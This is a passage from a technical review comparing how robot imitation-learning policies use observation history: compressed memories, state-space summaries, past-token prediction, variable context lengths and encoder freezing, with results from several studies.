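HALO never deletes an entry, but it loses detail before storage because it reduces each camera image to a single embedding. The policy can't go back to the image for something it failed to encode. It may also be unable to make a decision that depends on more than eight separate moments, and retrieval gets slower as the memory grows.

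### Compressing everything outside the window

Other designs learn a summary instead of choosing moments. *VPWEM* (Lei, Liang and colleagues, 2026) gives a diffusion policy its last two observations, called working memory, and two embeddings that summarize everything older, called episodic memory. A small transformer produces the episodic memory from its own earlier summaries and a store of recent frames that are no longer in working memory. In most of the paper's tests, the store keeps one frame in 20 and holds eight, so it reaches back only about 160 steps. Information from before then reaches the policy only through the summaries.

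The memory is too small to hold every incidental detail of a run. Three training measures also discourage the policy from depending on such details: randomly hiding memory embeddings 30% of the time, picking a random frame from each stretch of the recording, and stopping the training signal from flowing back through the stored frames. Lei and colleagues didn't test these measures separately, so their individual effects are unknown.

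In a simulated dishwasher-unloading task, VPWEM succeeded 58.3% of the time. Policies with past-token prediction succeeded 45.0% to 49.6% of the time with windows of four to 64 observations, and 40.4% with 128. VPWEM took 0.22 seconds per prediction, compared with 0.72 for the longest window. On a real robot that had to return a roll of tape to the plate it came from, VPWEM succeeded 67% of the time over 30 trials, compared with 37% for a policy with only a short window. That window was too short to identify the right plate, so the result shows the value of memory but is weak evidence about shortcuts.

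The summary loses information over time. Lei and colleagues trained a network to reconstruct the first observation of a run from the policy's memory. Early in the run, the error was about 20 times lower with episodic memory than with working memory, but after 400 steps it was only about four times lower. Using more embeddings helped slightly late in the run, though using too many lowered success.

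Lei and colleagues also tested key events and MemER's approach in simulation. Both worked in a task where the robot had to remember which cup hid a ball, but not in one where it had to place a block on the peg farthest from the block's starting position. They used a vision-language model with only two billion parameters, far smaller than the one in the original MemER, so this isn't a fair test of either method at its best.

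Guan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *DSSP*, compress the history further, into a single vector, and keep no store of frames at all. They use a state-space model called Mamba, a modern relative of the recurrent network, which updates its hidden state s at each step:

s_t = A_t s_{t−1} + B_t x_t

Here x_t is the encoded observation. A_t controls how much of the old state is kept, and B_t controls how much of the new observation is added. Both depend on x_t, so the network can learn to barely change the state over a hundred similar frames but still update it when a bottle lands in a basket. The policy receives the resulting state as a summary of the past, along with its last two or three observations.

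DSSP also predicts the next observation, in encoded form, from the summary and the current action, to steer the summary away from irrelevant detail. This extra prediction raised success on six long simulated tasks only slightly, from 69.5% to 71.3%.

The length of the history made a larger difference on the same tasks, and it affected Mamba and a transformer in opposite ways:

| History length | Transformer (%) | Mamba (%) |
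|---|---|---|
| 10 steps | 68.0 | 53.0 |
| 20 steps | 61.8 | 60.0 |
| Whole run | 66.0 | 71.3 |

The transformer did best with the shortest history, as expected from the coverage argument. Mamba improved with every extension, even though both networks faced the same number of possible histories at each length. The way a network compresses raw histories can therefore affect how well it copes with the same data, so coverage is not the only factor.

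Guan and colleagues also added noise to the last three encoded observations during rollouts. At a moderate noise level, DSSP's success rate fell from 71.3% to 37.0%, while that of a policy with the same kind of camera input but only a short history fell from 58.7% to 15.8%. DSSP was evidently using older information. The test can't show whether it used the right information, because a summary that recorded only elapsed time would also remain usable despite noise in recent frames.

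On a real robot, DSSP's average success rate over three tasks was 70%, compared with 30% for the short-history policy. The largest gain was in tapping a target exactly three times, where success rose from 15% to 85%. As in the example of the three scoops, a memoryless policy could succeed by luck at most about 15% of the time.

Guan and colleagues also prove that adding history never raises the lowest achievable training loss, and lowers it whenever the past helps predict the demonstrator's action. The proof doesn't address the risk of long histories, because copying at the traffic light also lowers the training loss.

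A single vector must leave out a great deal, and the prediction target favours facts that affect the next moment. The plate on which a roll of tape began doesn't affect the next frame until the robot moves to put the tape back, so only the action loss trains DSSP to remember it. Compression may work worst for such facts. In tests by Shah and colleagues, a Mamba policy succeeded in 20% of runs when it had to fetch an object seen earlier, against 64% for HALO, and in 18% when it had to return an object to its container, against 32%. HALO also had the extra questions, so architecture doesn't explain the whole gap. But most of the six tasks on which DSSP did well involve stacking or putting away objects that mostly stay in view, which depends less on remembering one fact from much earlier.

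## How architecture, data and training targets change the effect of history

*Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne, Tang and colleagues, 2025) repeated the copycat study's main test on newer robot policies. Some still copied their past actions too much, but diffusion policies relied on theirs too little.

### Too much dependence on past actions, and too little

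Torne and colleagues compared diffusion policies with regression policies on three simulated robomimic tasks, giving both a history of observations. The regression policies predict one action sequence and learn by reducing its squared error. The researchers calculated each policy's action predictability ratio. A ratio above 1 means the policy's actions are easier to predict from earlier actions than the demonstrator's are.

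The regression policies had ratios above 1, like the MuJoCo clones. The diffusion policies had ratios of roughly 0.1 to 0.01, so the error in predicting their actions was 10 to 100 times the error in predicting the demonstrator's. Torne and colleagues conclude that these policies underuse the past even though they have access to it. One possible reason is that a diffusion policy starts each action chunk from new noise, so it may go left around an obstacle in one chunk and right in the next.

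The ratio can't show that this is the reason, though. The same diffusion policies succeeded in 17% of runs on one task and never on the other two. Erratic movements are hard to predict whatever made the robot fail, so the low ratio could be a result of the failure rather than its cause.

### Predicting past actions as well as future ones

Past-token prediction adds the actions the robot has already taken to what the policy must predict:

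(â_{t−k}, …, â_t, …, â_{t+l}) = π(o_{t−k}, …, o_t)

The robot carries out only the predicted actions from time t onwards. The policy doesn't receive past actions as input, so it has to infer them from the images and encode them in its internal features. Earlier remedies, such as the adversary, tried to remove this information. The two approaches are consistent only if some policies depend too much on past actions and others too little.

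With a window of 16 observations, training the policy to predict more of its past actions (none, then 8, then 16) moved the predictability ratio towards 1 and increased success. Giving the policy its last 16 actions as input without this extra training target did not have the same effect, and the policy still did badly.

Training on long image histories takes a lot of computer memory, so Torne and colleagues split the training into stages. They first trained the image encoder in a policy that saw only two frames. They then froze the encoder, computed the features of every frame once, and trained the rest of the network on the stored features. On the Push-T task, in which the robot pushes a T-shaped block into place, past-token prediction helped when they applied it to the action-producing part of the network, but results were much worse when they applied it only to the encoder.

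The reconstructed past can also help in choosing among samples. At each decision, the policy draws several action sequences and keeps the one whose past part best matches what the robot really did:

choose the sample i with the smallest Σ (â_τ^{(i)} − a_τ)², summed over the past steps τ

If the robot has just moved left around a block, this rule discards a sample whose past goes right, since that sample will probably continue right. Drawing five samples instead of one raised success by about 5% on three hard tasks with limited training.

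### Results in simulation and on real robots

The table gives success rates in per cent. Policies labelled "No history" saw two frames, and the others saw 16 observations by default. The last two tasks are new and require memory. In one, a robot has to return a block to where it started. The other is a longer version of Square.

| Task | Diffusion, no history | Diffusion, plain history | Diffusion, past-token prediction | Regression, no history | Regression, plain history | Regression, past-token prediction |
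|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 67 | 59 | 62 | 64 | 31 | 40 |
| Square | 79 | 17 | 89 | 19 | 78 | 74 |
| Tool Hang | 51 | 0 | 75 | 14 | 40 | 41 |
| Transport | 60 | 0 | 67 | 48 | 51 | 63 |
| Return a block | 28 | 20 | 98 | 43 | 100 | 99 |
| Long Square | 12 | 3 | 93 | 0 | 89 | 90 |
| Average | 49.5 | 16.5 | 80.7 | 31.3 | 64.8 | 67.8 |

Plain history cut the diffusion policies' average success by two-thirds, but adding past-token prediction raised it far above its level without history. For the regression policies, plain history doubled average success, and past-token prediction added only three points. Their success doubled even though plain history left their actions more predictable than the demonstrator's, so a predictability ratio above 1 evidently doesn't mean that history has done a policy more harm than good.

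Past-token prediction also made the policies less dependent on action chunks. When they chose a new action at every step, success on Long Square was 2% with two observations and 81% with 16.

On four real-robot tasks, such as moving exactly two scoops or swapping one roll of tape for another, diffusion policies without history averaged 15%, and those with past-token prediction averaged 70%. Policies with history but no past-token prediction scored near zero on three of the four tasks. They missed grasps and put things down in the wrong place, while the policies without history tended to replace the wrong object or miscount.

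The method gave uneven results in later tests. In *BPP*, Mark and colleagues attribute this to whether past actions reveal how far the task has progressed. They do in the mug task, because each movement shows which mug has gone where. In the drawer search, the robot pulls its arm away both after finding a drawer empty and after a failed grasp, so a policy can predict that movement perfectly without knowing which of the two happened. Past actions can also carry too much detail. In a simulated task of putting two lemons in a bowl, they encode where the demonstrator happened to find each lemon, and a policy that learns this may overfit.

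The length of the history matters too. In *Gated Memory Policy* (Gao, Liu et al., 2026), diffusion policies with a plain history of 120 steps did significantly worse on Tool Hang, Square and Transport than those with 16 steps or none. Past-token prediction did not prevent the drop. Yet plain history did well on two simulated tasks that required memory, including returning a cube to the bin it came from.

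### Nearly 200 policies with different context lengths

Agarwal, Wei and colleagues at MIT doubted that plain history deserved its bad reputation, because few studies had varied the data and the network along with the context length. To test this, they trained close to 200 diffusion policies in *Training and Evaluating Diffusion Policies with Long Context Lengths* (2026), using three simulated tasks that a policy can solve from a few frames and two that require memory. In the memory tasks, a robot moves a block from one of two places to the centre, withdraws its arm, and then returns the block to where it started. The robot pushes the block in one task and grasps it in the other.

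They chose a usual number of demonstrations for each task, and also trained with half and double that number. The table shows results for their preferred network, with context length counted in observations.

| Task | Demonstrations (half, usual, double) | Longest context | Long context with half the data | Long context with double the data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lift | 25, 50, 100 | 20 | No drop | No drop |
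| Square | 50, 100, 200 | 20 | Worse than short | No significant drop |
| Push-T | 80, 160, 320 | 20 | Worse than short | Smaller drop |
| Grasp and return | 12, 24, 48 | 48 | Good | Better still |
| Push and return | 24, 48, 96 | 80 | Worse than short | Good |

Twelve demonstrations were enough for a policy with a long history to learn the grasping task, while the pushing task needed 48. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this difference to how much error each movement tolerates. A gripper that closes off-centre still holds the block, and their successful grasping policies were off by more than a centimetre on average. A slightly misplaced push, however, turns the block, and the next push has to correct for that.

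Each success rate comes from 200 trials, but only one training run. The rates are also somewhat inflated, because the researchers usually tested several saved versions of each policy and reported the best result, as in robomimic.

### Failing to manipulate or failing to remember

A policy can fail the return tasks because it never gets the block back to either place, or because it chooses the wrong one. To tell these apart, Agarwal and colleagues split success into two parts:

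task success = manipulation completion × contextual success

Manipulation completion is the share of runs in which the robot moves the block to the centre and then to either of the two starting places. Contextual success is the share of those runs in which it chooses the correct place. Guessing would give a contextual success of about 50%.

On the pushing task, long-history policies trained on half the data often failed to complete the manipulation, but the runs that finished mostly ended at the right place. With more data, manipulation completion and task success rose together. Agarwal and colleagues therefore suggest that long-context policies fail mainly because they haven't learned to handle the block, and rarely because they don't retain where it came from. The missed grasps that Torne's and Mark's groups both saw in policies with plain history are consistent with this explanation.

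Contextual success leaves out every run that didn't finish, and losing track of the past may have stopped some of them. In a hypothetical set of 200 runs, the policy loses track of the past in 100. Ninety of those stall, and the other ten finish at a random place, which is correct in five cases. Of the 100 runs that keep track, 70 finish, all correctly. Manipulation completion is then 80/200, or 40%, and contextual success is 75/80, or 94%. From these figures, poor manipulation would look like the problem, although losing track of the past caused 95 of the 125 failures.

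This confusion occurred in the grasping task. Policies with only four observations did poorly at completing the manipulation, however much data they received. Four observations weren't enough to distinguish the way to the centre from the way back, so the policies switched between the two, jerked the arm into unfamiliar positions and failed to grasp. In the pushing task, the robot's side of the block shows the direction of travel, and policies with short histories completed the manipulation easily.

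The return tasks also require very little memory, since the policy only has to remember which of two places to return to. Mark and colleagues found that a policy did lose count on its own runs in the password experiment, where it had to count up to seven presses. Both results can be correct for their own tasks.

### Three ways to connect history to the action network

Agarwal and colleagues compared three networks for removing noise from the actions. Two are U-Nets, convolutional networks that process the action sequence at several time scales.

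- U-Net with FiLM joins the features of all past observations into one long list of numbers. From that list it calculates how much to scale and shift the signals inside the U-Net.
- U-Net with cross-attention keeps the features of each time step separate, marks them with their position in time, and learns how much weight to give each one.
- The diffusion transformer, or DiT, also uses cross-attention but replaces the U-Net with transformer layers.

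The FiLM and cross-attention U-Nets performed about equally well with short histories. With long histories and little data, cross-attention did better, and the gap shrank as data increased. The policies also differ in size. The FiLM policy grows from about 89 million parameters with two observations to 235 million with 80, while the cross-attention policy stays at 151 million. This doesn't explain the gap, because the results with half the data did not change when both policies had the same number of parameters.

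The transformer did much worse in simulation, even though Agarwal and colleagues had enlarged it and removed a restriction on how actions within a chunk could influence one another. It failed almost completely on the pushing task, and its Push-T results with 2 and 20 observations followed much the same trend as those of Torne and colleagues, who had used a smaller version of the same design. Agarwal and colleagues suspect that this network was partly responsible for the problems that earlier studies attributed to long histories.

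This plausibly explains some of the collapse in the diffusion columns above, but not all of it. With past-token prediction, the smaller transformer averaged about 81% on the same tasks, so it could both perform the movements and use the history. It seems to learn poorly from a long history when it is trained only to predict future actions.

Gao and colleagues use a transformer with a gate that gives it access to stored past images and actions only when needed. When they trained the gate together with the policy, the policy tended to use as much history as it could. They therefore train one policy with memory and one without, and compare their errors on held-out demonstrations. A small network then learns to open the gate where memory clearly lowers the error. On the robomimic tasks, the gate stayed shut almost all the time, and the policy remained competitive with policies that had no history.

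Held-out error can be misleading because a policy can also lower it by copying the previous action. In the traffic-light example, the gate could learn to open only on the frames where copying works. This problem didn't arise on the robomimic tasks, since the two policies had similar errors there. A driving dataset would be a harder test.

### Training on several context lengths

To help policies learn from little data, Agarwal and colleagues vary how much history the policy sees during training. At each training step, they draw a length m and show the policy only its last m observations. In the "progressive" version, training starts with the shortest length and adds longer ones during the first half. After that, 80% of the examples have the full length and the rest have a random shorter one. The short examples teach the policy to handle objects using recent frames, which requires fewer demonstrations,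 and the long ones let it learn when the past matters.

With half the usual data, this raised success to between 1.25 and 2 times that of the best policy trained on long histories alone. The resulting policies matched the best short-history ones, so on Push-T and Square the long history no longer did any harm. On the pushing task, matching a short-history policy is a weaker result, because such a policy should have to guess where the block came from.

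The best version of variable-length training depended on the amount of data. The progressive schedule worked best where long histories had been harmful, as long as the policy predicted only a few past actions. Where plain history already worked, it was better to skip the schedule's gradual start and predict all the past actions. Agarwal and colleagues say that designers can use variable-length training without first checking whether they have enough data, but designers still need some check of this kind to choose the better version.

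The method resembles history dropout, except that it always keeps the most recent frames. Two frames are enough to infer the last action, so the method probably reduces overfitting to long histories more than it reduces copying.

Training a policy on short histories doesn't guarantee that it will work with them. *WorldToken* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a policy that compresses each observation into one token and learns from every history length between one and ten decisions. One version succeeded in 47.5% of simulated kitchen tasks with ten decisions of history. When the researchers hid everything but the current observation, its success rate fell by 17.8 percentage points, while hiding the older half of the history lowered it by only about one point. The policy depended heavily on its last few observations, even though a tenth of its training predictions had used only one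 observation. The test can't show whether that dependence was harmful.

### Unlimited demonstrations

Adding history can hurt a policy even when data is unlimited, so a shortage of data can't be the only cause of the harm. Park and Levine tested this in simulation with scripted demonstrators that move smoothly, vary their strategies and sometimes make mistakes, as people do. The script produced new demonstrations throughout training, so the policies couldn't overfit to a fixed set. Adding the previous 24 states still lowered success, even though it also lowered the training loss and the error of the predicted actions.

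Park and Levine offer two explanations without choosing between them. The policy may have learned to copy its previous action, or the larger input may have made the policy more likely to reach unfamiliar situations. They worked mainly with exact positions instead of images, so a poor image encoder is unlikely to be the cause.

A related test suggests that the form of the history matters. Park and Levine trained a policy that saw only one state, chosen at random from the current state and the nine before it, and that chose a new action at every step. It performed strongly, though not as well as a policy with action chunks. A policy that saw only the current state almost completely failed. Lazzati and colleagues had already found with human demonstrations that such delayed policies can capture behaviour that depends on the past. A single old state gives the policy some information about the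 past without giving it a sequence from which to infer its last action.

Park and Levine found that even multiplying the input position coordinates by 10 or 0.1, which neither adds nor removes information, led to very different success rates, although training and held-out errors were nearly identical. In one task, they also compared each policy's actions with what the scripted demonstrator would have done in the situations the policy reached. This error predicted success better than the held-out error did.

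These results don't contradict the MIT study, whose largest dataset had 320 demonstrations. More data can remove the harm caused by overfitting, but even unlimited data from the same demonstrator would contain few of the histories that a learner produces through its own mistakes.

*Short-to-Long Distillation* (2025) adds such histories deliberately. A teacher policy with a short history and long action chunks generates new training data, with noise added during its runs to produce a wider range of past actions. A student with a long history then learns from this data. With 1,000 of the generated sequences, the student matched the teacher in static simulated tasks and did up to 40% better when the environment changed at random. In the study, a longer record of past actions could also replace long chunks of future ones when there was enough data, which lets the robot react sooner.

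The method makes the student more consistent and faster to react, but it doesn't teach new memory skills. If the teacher can't track whether it has added one scoop or two, its demonstrations can't train the student to count them.

### Whether to freeze the image encoder

Three groups have reached different conclusions about freezing an encoder that learned from short histories. Torne and colleagues treat it as a way to save computation without affecting success. Agarwal and colleagues found that it contributes to success, at least when combined with predicting past actions. In *BPP*'s password task, freezing the encoder lowered the score by 12 points.

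The experiments differ in ways that could account for much of this. Torne and colleagues compared frozen and trainable encoders over the same two days of training. The frozen version matched the trainable one in a fifth of the time and overtook it within two-fifths, but a trainable encoder with a long history completes far fewer passes over the data in that period. The comparison shows that freezing is efficient, but it doesn't show which version would perform better with unlimited training time.

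Agarwal and colleagues instead trained both versions for a fixed number of steps. Freezing generally helped, though not on Push-T. Predicting past actions had no consistent benefit by itself in their tests. It improved long-history policies on Square and Push-T with the usual amount of data, but made little difference with half as much. Choosing samples that match past actions brought no real gain. On Square, the policy succeeded in 176 of 200 runs with this rule and 175 without it. On Push-T, it succeeded in 190 with the rule and 188 without it.

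Mark and colleagues froze an encoder trained on single frames, whereas Torne and colleagues' encoder was trained on two. They also tested freezing without past-action prediction, on 600 demonstrations of a task where the policy has to tell from past frames which buttons the robot pressed. An encoder trained to choose the next movement from one frame may not need to keep that detail. With fewer demonstrations and simpler memory demands, freezing may help by leaving the network fewer ways to overfit. This would reconcile the three results, but nobody has varied the encoder's training, the amount of data and the task together.

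### The marshmallow task in two laboratories

The widest disagreement concerns the marshmallow task, on which Mark and colleagues found that plain history did worse than no history (25% against 40%). Agarwal and colleagues adapted the task to their own robot and achieved a high success rate over 20 trials with plain history and fewer than half as many demonstrations. The set-ups differed in several respects:

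| | *BPP* | Agarwal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 250, including missed grasps and retries | 100 |
| History | Four past frames, three seconds apart | 92 consecutive observations |
| Past actions as a training target | No | Yes |
| Future actions predicted at once | 50 | About 16 |
| Cameras | Four | Two |
| Commands | Joint positions | Position and angle of the gripper |
| Signal at the end | Pressing a red button | Closing the gripper at a platform of red blocks |
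| Network | Transformer | Two U-Nets and a transformer |

"Plain history" means different things in the two studies. Agarwal and colleagues train all their plain policies to predict past actions, so the closer comparison in *BPP* is its version of past-token prediction, which scored 35%. Using that score narrows the gap only slightly. The choice of network doesn't explain the gap either, because all three of the MIT networks did about equally well, although the transformer often regrasped unnecessarily and bumped into the bowl.

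The spacing of the frames is a more likely cause. With three seconds between frames, a policy can miss the moment when the marshmallows fall, and a few failed grasps can push the first handful out of the 12-second window. Mark and colleagues chose the window to hold enough information for the task, but a continuous record may be easier to learn from. The starting conditions were demanding in both laboratories because the target bowl could already contain marshmallows, so the robot couldn't judge its progress by looking into it.

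Agarwal and colleagues mention the different robots as a possible reason for the difference in results, and add that an inaccurate grasp can still succeed when the bowl is full of marshmallows. That was equally true in the other laboratory, so it can't explain the difference. Training both groups' networks on both sets of demonstrations would show how much of the difference comes from the data and how much from the training.
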